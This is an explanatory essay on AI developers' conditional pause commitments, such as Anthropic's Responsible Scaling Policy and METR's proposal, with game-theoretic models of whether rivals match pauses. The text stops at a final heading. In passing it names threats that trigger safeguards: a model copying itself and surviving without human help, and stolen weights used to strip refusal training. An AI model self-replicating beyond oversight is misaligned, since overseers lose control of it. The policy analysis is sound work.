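# Conditional pause commitments by AI developers: can they change what competitors do and what the industry treats as normal?

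## What is a conditional scaling commitment, and what was it meant to achieve?

A conditional pause commitment is a promise by an AI company to delay or stop the training or release of a model if the model reaches a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy built around such a promise in September 2023. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. One hope was that a company's promise would change what its competitors do and, eventually, what the law requires.

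The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Developers use "scaling" to mean making the next model more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. The weights matter for safety because anyone who steals them can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

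Some of the abilities that make a model useful, such as knowledge of biology, could also make it dangerous. Developers have therefore written scaling policies, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

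### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. His main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise, but with the model's help would have, say, a better than 10 percent chance of success. Few people today know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who wanted to make one.

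Anthropic's first policy contains a promise of this kind, although the company wrote of "non-state attackers", such as terrorist groups, rather than novices. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely copied from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its current model at the time, sat at level 2. Such a model might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophe compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. (Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would also put it at level 3.)

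Under the policy, Anthropic tests whether a successor model has reached level 3 each time the model's "effective compute" grows fourfold, even if that happens in the middle of training. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power. The company also tests every three months to catch other kinds of improvement. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning early, at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach level 3. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below level 3.

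If the alarm sounds, Anthropic's next steps depend on its safeguards. To continue training, it needs security that makes hackers and terrorists unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that even a state could not overcome without significant expense. To release the model, or even use it in-house, Anthropic also needs protection against misuse. This includes automatic detection of dangerous requests and a trial in which world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each subject without getting the model to help with weapons.

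Anthropic continues training only if the security is in place. Otherwise, it stops and investigates whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company writes better tests and resumes training. If the model really is close to level 3, training stays suspended until the security exists. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights and senior staff consider whether to delete them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

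On the second page, in bold type, Anthropic makes a general promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at reasonable cost to the company.

### The METR proposal

The design came largely from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explains the design, came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had already taken the group's advice and thanked it in the policy. METR credits much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

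In METR's view, a good policy must cover five things. The developer states which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe (limits) and which protective measures it needs to contain the risk (protections). It describes how it will catch early warning signs (evaluation) and whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly (response). Finally, it explains how outsiders can verify all this and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way (accountability). For the most extreme cases, such as a model that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

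METR meant conditional scaling commitments to appeal both to people who fear an AI catastrophe and to people who think that fear is overblown, because developers would halt if tests supported the fear and continue if they did not. This approach depends on reliable tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was very new. It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, METR edited the page because some readers worried that it seemed to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one.

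METR also saw that the plan could fail, or even increase the risk, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could.

### Conditional on danger, conditional on rivals

That worry brings in a second meaning of "conditional", because a promise can also depend on what rivals do. In the biological weapons case, the pause is conditional on danger, and happens only if the tests show a dangerous ability and the safeguards are missing.

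A unilateral commitment holds whatever competitors do, while a competitor-contingent commitment applies only if rivals are behind or are taking comparable precautions. Suppose two companies each promise to stop if their model can help to make a biological weapon and their security is not ready, but the second company's promise applies only if no less careful rival is close behind. If both companies reach that point when a reckless competitor is a month away from the same capability, the first has to stop and the second may carry on. METR recommended some flexibility of this sort. Developers usually provide it through an escape clause, which releases them from the promise when a less careful rival is ahead or close behind.

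Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to a unilateral commitment. In a footnote, the company said it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other developers' models did. It made one exception, for an emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. However, its board could amend the policy.

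An immediate, unconditional pause would stop development now, without waiting for a trigger, and leave open when it may resume. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for such a pause had no coherent policy, whereas a scaling policy was concrete and available. Christiano was more sympathetic. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a durable, global and properly enforced pause that also covered the production of some computer hardware would reduce risk more than scaling policies could. He thought it unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because development might move to countries with laxer rules and hardware would keep accumulating, allowing developers to catch up faster later.

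### Three goals

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a retrospective account of three original goals, which he says reflect only his own thinking. He is not a neutral source, because he worked with METR on the 2023 proposal, is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company full-time in January 2025, and led the February 2026 revision in which Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise.

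One aim of conditional scaling commitments was to press companies into building safeguards. A developer that has publicly declared certain protections necessary for safe training will work hard to have them ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with its own level 3 standard.

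Karnofsky also wanted developers to test practices that law could later adopt. If several large developers already used a safeguard, or had agreed that it mattered, legislators would find it easier to require. He hoped voluntary practice would become the minimum that regulation required if political will was strong, though it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

The remaining goal was for people inside and outside the companies to know when AI was becoming dangerous. Researchers were already testing models for dangerous abilities, and Karnofsky hoped scaling policies would help by tying those tests to specific accounts of how harm might occur.

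### How a promise might reach other companies

The most direct route is matching, in which a rival adopts the same restraint. The rival may write the restraint into its published policy, which requires little sacrifice, or actually hold back a model, which may require a great deal.

A rival may also use the document as a template. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in the idea, Anthropic said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. One early supporter, in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, also gave "helping other labs act well" as a reason to be excited.

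The commitments were also meant to inform regulation, which would bind even developers that had no wish to imitate others. METR expected developers to try out their policies, outsiders to compare and criticise them, and regulators to draw on the practices that survived and on the people who had run them. In a 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky gave a rough timetable of one to two years of voluntary commitments, then growing emphasis on formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible once the practices had matured. Christiano estimated that very good policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold, but his estimate relied heavily on regulation. When a reader called the figure wild, he replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development".

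The last route is to persuade others with evidence. As Anthropic describes its original plan, on reaching a threshold the company would put its own safeguards in place, then show other developers and governments its test results and urge them to act too.

These routes depend on different aspects of the promise. A company can copy a template whether or not its author means to keep to it, and legislators mainly need to see that a practice is workable. Persuasion by evidence depends on tests that give clear answers. But a rival has to believe Anthropic will keep its promise to stop before it holds back its own model in response.

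### Was a pause ever the aim?

Karnofsky says that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal", though he allows that a few developers far ahead of the rest might have slowed things down somewhat. He says that none of his three goals needed ironclad commitments, and that the model as he saw it never involved asking responsible companies to slow down alone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, remembers Anthropic staff describing something much firmer. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he writes that employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says none of them told him that it held only if other companies adopted something similar. Most of those conversations were private, but one exchange is on record. In 2023 a critic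 complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, and quoted the sentence in bold type.

In 2026, Hubinger defended himself by saying that he had been explaining where the policy drew its lines, not promising that they would never move. He added that his case for scaling policies had always depended on their turning into regulation. Habryka responded by comparing this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and shares them. Few users would accept that the site had kept its word. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. He acknowledges that the second version of Anthropic's policy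 included a clause about competitors, but reads it as a provision for emergencies, not as a general condition.

Anthropic's own documents mostly support the critics. In its statement on the British proposals, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the 2023 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Christiano, one of the designers, also wrote in 2023 that early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protective measures could not be ready quickly enough.

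Karnofsky's account of his own view is better supported. His 2024 essay discusses escape clauses and argues that regulation will be necessary, and Habryka himself says that Karnofsky, unlike others at Anthropic, has been clear and consistent. Karnofsky also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding unilateral promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

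Someone can support a commitment to pause while hoping that it never leads to one. Christiano wrote that the goal was to avoid ever having to stop, and one participant in the 2026 discussion suggested that Karnofsky might have favoured writing a pause into the policy because the prospect would push the company to get its safeguards ready. Karnofsky himself thinks most of the pressure arose because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly declared the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. That pressure may well be enough to get safeguards built inside one company, but it gives a competitor much less reason to hold back a model of its own.

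## When would a rival gain by matching a promise to pause?

Whether a competitor holds back its own model depends partly on what it would gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple ways to describe the situation. In each, firms A and B decide whether to Pause or Continue. The numbers show how much a firm values each outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

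| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both continue | 1 each | 1 each |
| One firm continues alone | 4 for that firm, 0 for the firm that paused | 3 for that firm, 0 for the firm that paused |

In the prisoner's dilemma, B does better by continuing whatever A does. If A pauses, B gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing; if A continues, B gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. The same holds for A, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both paused. Both continuing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

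In the assurance game, or stag hunt, racing is so dangerous that winning alone is worth less than a shared pause. B now prefers to pause if A pauses and to continue if A continues. Both firms pausing and both racing are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck racing because neither trusts the other to pause.

Suppose A promises to pause whatever B does, and B believes it. In the dilemma, B continues and gets 4, while A gets nothing. In the assurance game, B pauses too, because it gets 4 by pausing and only 3 by continuing.

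In the assurance game, B can gain by pausing even if it is not certain that A will. If the probability that A will pause is p, B's expected payoff is 4p from pausing and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from continuing, so B should pause if p is above one half. In the dilemma, B's expected payoff is 3p from pausing and 1 + 3p from continuing, so continuing is better by 1 however likely A is to pause.

The threshold of one half depends on these particular numbers. The more the players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less confidence they need in each other, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on rivalry between states over AI far more capable than humans. If a shared pause were worth 10 to each player instead of 4, B would pause if it thought A had more than a one-in-eight chance of pausing.

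### "I pause if you pause"

A can do better in the dilemma by making its promise depend on B. Suppose A promises to pause if B pauses and continue if B continues, and suppose A can see what B does before acting. B can no longer get the 4 that comes from continuing alone. It gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it continues, so pausing is now its best choice.

Once B has stopped, A can get 4 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it, so B has to judge how likely A is to keep the promise. With these numbers, B should pause only if it puts that chance above one third. In the assurance game, A has no such temptation, because it gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it.

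In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains how people make such promises believable. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is unconvincing, because the seller knows the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

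A developer could do the same by attaching a penalty to its promise. In the dilemma, A gains 1 by breaking its word after B has paused. If doing so also cost it 2, in fines or lost reputation, continuing alone would be worth only 2 to A, and it would rather stay paused for 3. (What could impose such a cost on an AI company is a separate problem.)

Unlike Schelling's buyer, who binds himself to get more, a developer that promises to pause commits to accepting less, so it benefits only if the promise changes what its rivals do. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do therefore fails in the dilemma even if everyone believes it, because B can keep developing without ending the other developer's pause.

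The other side also has to see the commitment. Schelling notes that people can stake their reputation on a promise only if both the promise and the outcome are public. Customers soon notice that a company has not released a model, but a rival may not be able to tell whether training inside a data centre has stopped. A and B can also both continue indefinitely without breaking their word if each says "I pause if you pause" and waits for the other to go first.

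### A third firm

With more than two firms, a conditional promise has to specify how many of the others must pause. In a three-firm version of the dilemma, each firm starts with 1 point, loses 1 if it pauses, and gains 1.5 for every rival that pauses.

| | Each firm that pauses gets | Each firm that continues gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three pause | 3 | – |
| Two pause | 1.5 | 4 |
| One pauses | 0 | 2.5 |
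| None pauses | – | 1 |

Suppose firms A and B each promise to pause only if everyone does. If firm C has the same payoffs and believes their promises, it joins, since a universal pause gives it 3 and a universal race gives it 1. But if C thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects to win an open race, it might value that race at 3.5 and continue. A and B are then released from their promises, so they race too and get 1 each, although they could have had 1.5 each by pausing without C.

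A and B could relax the condition and promise to pause if at least one other firm does. They would then get 1.5 each, but C would get 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so even a firm that takes the danger seriously would have a reason to stay out.

C might also hold out as a bargaining tactic. It has reason to refuse if it expects A and B to settle for pausing without it, but it will give in if it is convinced that they will race unless it joins. Schelling compares such contests to two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one, where each driver would rather the other backed up.

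Adding firms also makes pausing riskier for B in the assurance game. If a single firm racing ahead spoils the pause for everyone, B gets 4 from pausing only if all its rivals pause too. Pausing is then B's better choice only if the chance that they all pause is above 50 percent. If rivals decide independently, B needs to be about 71 percent sure of each when there are two, and about 94 percent sure of each when there are eleven, which is GovAI's count of the companies that followed Anthropic.

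Having more firms can also turn a milder problem into a dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises Schelling's point, from his later work on groups, that each firm has less and less reason to hold back as more firms join, if its gain from continuing stays the same while its share of the resulting harm shrinks.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race concerns how much care developers take, not whether they stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

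The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and there is little to gain from cutting corners. When μ is small, a reckless team can beat a more capable one. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing, and they work out the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these results:

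| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, one that cuts corners slightly improves its chance of winning, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases occur half the time with two teams but only one time in five with five teams, so cutting corners looks more attractive when there are more teams.

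Knowing every team's capability is also dangerous, because the leading team then takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. It can be careful when it has a long lead, but it drops its precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if skill matters little (low μ) and enmity is low.

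The findings on information point to a problem with conditional pause commitments. The test results that Anthropic planned to share might persuade rivals that the danger is real, but they would also reveal how far the company had got. An escape clause has the same drawback, since a developer has to know how close its rivals are to use one. The model includes only the harmful side of disclosure, because its teams already know how dangerous their work is and can learn only who is ahead.

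More recent work on companies supports the finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Commitment devices can help in some of the situations the paper covers.

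### How much danger is enough?

The dilemma becomes an assurance game when a firm would rather stay paused alongside a paused rival than continue alone. The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the conditions for this. Suppose winning the race with an AI under control is worth 1, nobody building it is worth 0, and losing control of it is worth −D. If the chance of losing control is q, a firm that continues alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qD. This is less than 0, the value of a shared pause, when q is greater than 1/(1 + D).

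If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a firm prefers a shared pause only when the chance of losing control exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to two writers who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, since a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons, because a country that has agreed not to build advanced AI has nothing to retaliate with if the other side builds it in secret. He concluded that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" for restraint to make sense.

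Ash and Aschenbrenner are worried about losing the race. In the essay's model, that fear doesn't affect the 10 percent figure, because a firm deciding whether to overtake a paused rival is in no danger of losing to it. But it does affect how confident a firm must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and its chance is 20 percent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a firm should pause once it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62 percent. The fear of losing is therefore a real obstacle to pausing, but if the danger is this high, inspections that showed each side what the other was doing could remove that obstacle.

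At the other extreme, the danger may be too small for anyone to want a pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, a structure game theorists call deadlock. Players also build up a private risk of losing everything, and mutual safety is better over the whole race only if that risk can climb above about 13 percent. If it can't, a rival would not gain from a mutual pause.

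### A pause as a signal

The rival's decision depends on how much danger it sees, and A may be able to change the rival's mind about that. In principle, a company that stops work on a profitable model gives outsiders a reason to think it has found something alarming.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why actions can persuade when statements do not. People often cannot prove what they know or want, even when they are desperate to, but they can provide evidence of it by visibly giving something up, taking a risk or limiting their later choices.

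Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. It believes the company would issue a public warning 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not, since warnings are easy to issue and attract attention. A warning should therefore raise the government's estimate only to 27 percent. If the company would begin a long, expensive pause 50 percent of the time when the model was dangerous and only 5 percent of the time when it was not, a pause should raise the estimate to 71 percent.

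The same reasoning applies to rivals. A firm that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, would prefer to continue alone. If A's pause convinces it that the chance is 15 percent, it would prefer to join a shared pause. A pause that requires sacrifice could therefore turn a dilemma into an assurance game. It could also persuade a government to restrain the firms that remained unconvinced.

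The case against pausing alone is that it harms the company whether or not it persuades anyone. The company has no new models to sell, and investors and staff may leave for its competitors. It may lose its influence over legislators and industry practices. Its safety research also suffers, because that work needs computing power, which revenue pays for, and access to the most capable models. Less careful developers may move ahead during the pause, as METR warned in 2023.

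These losses also make the signal convincing, so a company that avoided them would weaken it. The company can, however, publish its evidence. If other researchers can repeat a test and see the same behaviour, people will be persuaded mainly by the results, and a short pause may be enough. If the evidence is ambiguous or too hazardous to publish, the company has to rely on the pause alone to persuade people, who may suspect that it wants publicity or rules that would protect its lead.

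A company can also delay a release for ordinary commercial reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may push firms to release systems too early, but may also lead them to wait so that they can learn from rivals who release first. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure that a company is waiting because of safety concerns.

### Which game are developers in?

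Seeing companies race doesn't tell us whether a rival would gain by matching a pause. Companies race in the prisoner's dilemma because racing is better for each of them whatever the others do, and in the assurance game because they expect the others to race. Support for a joint slowdown doesn't show which game they are in either, since firms in both prefer a shared pause to a shared race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him. Any of them might support a slowdown and still press ahead if the others stopped.

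According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. If Amodei and Musk consider catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good, then at those odds a shared pause would be at least as good for them as racing.

However, a company may not weigh the harm as the public would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which follows a race over time, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The economists note that restraint would be easier if firms also took account of the harm to society. This matters for the thresholds in scaling policies. An AI that escaped human control could destroy the company that built it, which makes an assurance game plausible. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims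 would be people outside the company. Unless lawsuits or public anger hurt the developer enough, it could still face a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether a firm gains by matching a pause also depends on what it would gain from speed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple test for two evenly matched countries. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, and that first place is worth 10 more than second. Accelerating alone is then worth 3 (30 percent of 10). If the harm from the shared danger of acceleration is less than 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual restraint is stable once they reach it, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the danger.

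Developers may overrate being first. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that competitors quickly copy AI advances and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters believe and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If these arguments are right, a firm would gain less by exploiting a rival's pause, and the rival could catch up more easily.

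Leaders and followers may also have different incentives to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win four times out of five if both sides acted alike. With moderate uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that the leader should pause, even against a racing opponent, once catastrophe is about 0.3 times as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing, even against a paused leader, until that ratio reaches about 1.8. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. If the same holds for companies, the developer best placed to promise a pause has rivals with little reason to match it.

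A prisoner's dilemma seems the safer assumption for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, and for companies that are behind. An assurance game is more plausible for loss of control, at least among developers whose leaders mean what they say about it.

The most telling evidence would be how a firm behaved when it knew a close rival had paused. In an assurance game it would pause too, even without a penalty for continuing, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on or speed up. The firm's internal forecasts of the revenue and market share it could gain during the rival's pause would also help. So would its plans from before the pause, because outsiders could not distinguish a firm that was matching its rival from one that had already run into technical trouble or had always meant to wait.

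## Can rivals hold each other back over a long race?

In a one-shot game, a firm that pauses cannot respond if its rival continues. In a longer race, it can resume development, and the threat of this may be enough to restrain the rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when the threat is strong enough.

### A race against safety

Two firms each choose a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per period. Safety, which stands for alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Firms that race pull ahead of safety, while firms that develop at speed g stay level with it.

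The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the safety level. There is no risk at or below that level. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any time. The disaster rate, called the hazard, may rise as the gap widens. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the firms still have models ahead of safety.

Until disaster strikes, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of exp(αA − βB) at each moment. Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms also discount future profits at a rate r.

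Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.25, and the hazard is the same at any distance above safety. One more unit of capability then raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 0.2 per period. If both pace, developing at speed g, their profits grow at only 0.1 per period, but without risk.

Racing therefore adds 0.1 to growth but exposes the firms to the hazard, so joint pacing is better for both once the hazard exceeds 0.1 (just under a 10 percent chance of disaster per period). The formulas for total value give the same threshold. For two firms that start level with safety, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 6.7 times current profit. Joint racing at hazard λ is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), which is also 6.7 when λ is 0.1, and less when λ is higher.

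This comparison tells us what the firms would pick if they could choose together, but each might still be tempted to race alone. Take a hazard of 0.2, and suppose each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever. The profit formula gives these values, again as multiples of current profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 6.7 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better for each firm whatever its rival does. But a firm that starts racing gets 10 only if its rival keeps pacing forever. If the rival also starts racing as soon as it notices, the firm gets 4, less than the 6.7 it gave up. So firms that can watch and respond to each other have no incentive to start racing first.

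### Three levels of danger

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position relative to its rival and to safety. If both firms are level with safety, they develop at speed g. If they are tied a little above safety, both pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind the other, it races to draw level. The leader waits for it, but sometimes races a little further first.

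Fudenberg and Koh ask whether each strategy, when both firms use it, is an equilibrium from every position the race might reach. With a constant hazard, the answer depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.1 and 0.25 in the example.

| Hazard per period | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No |
| From 0.1 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
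| Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

(When the hazard rises with distance, the paper replaces it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

Above the lower cutoff, joint pacing is better than joint racing. The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a leader that slows down alone. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's. A leader that slows from full speed to 0.5 while its rival races gives up 0.25 of growth per period without that benefit, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25.

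Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can get the other to pace simply by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader loses only 1.5 percent by pacing, but the rival does not slow down in return.

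A promise to pause could matter most in this middle range. As in the assurance game, each firm here does best to pace if it expects the other to pace. Below 0.1, a promise cannot help because the firms prefer to race, although the public might not want them to. Above 0.25, a leader has reason to slow down even if its rival never does.

Firms also have to start pausing early enough. At a hazard of 0.2, the formulas imply that two tied firms will pause only if they are less than about one unit above safety, which means a wait of about two periods. If they are further ahead, the wait is so long and dangerous that they prefer to keep racing and take the profits while they last. A capability threshold that triggers a pause only after models are far ahead of safeguards could therefore fail.

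Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth to match its pace. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2.

### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees the other's capability. But developers have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. The new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk only when the model is released.

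A firm that stops holding back can now race in secret for the length of the delay. With g at 0.5, a delay of two periods lets it build a lead of one unit before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the delay is longer.

In the numerical example, firms can keep pacing despite a delay of up to about 2.4 periods at a hazard of 0.15, and up to about 5.9 periods at 0.2. At 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, even half a period is too long. Once the hazard reaches 0.25, pacing is possible with any delay, but joint racing is also possible. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators.

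This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. In a continuing race, the same information also lets a firm respond when its rival pulls ahead.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can still do harm when firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only permanently. Each firm learns of a rival's stop after a random delay, and fears that the rival may be the kind that never stops.

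In one example, disaster has a 63 percent chance of striking within a period, and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting to check is too dangerous. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is shorter still, it is worth stopping first in the hope that a willing rival will quickly follow.

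Better monitoring could therefore weaken an agreement before strengthening it. But the example is extreme, and firms that trust each other more would not have this problem.

### More firms

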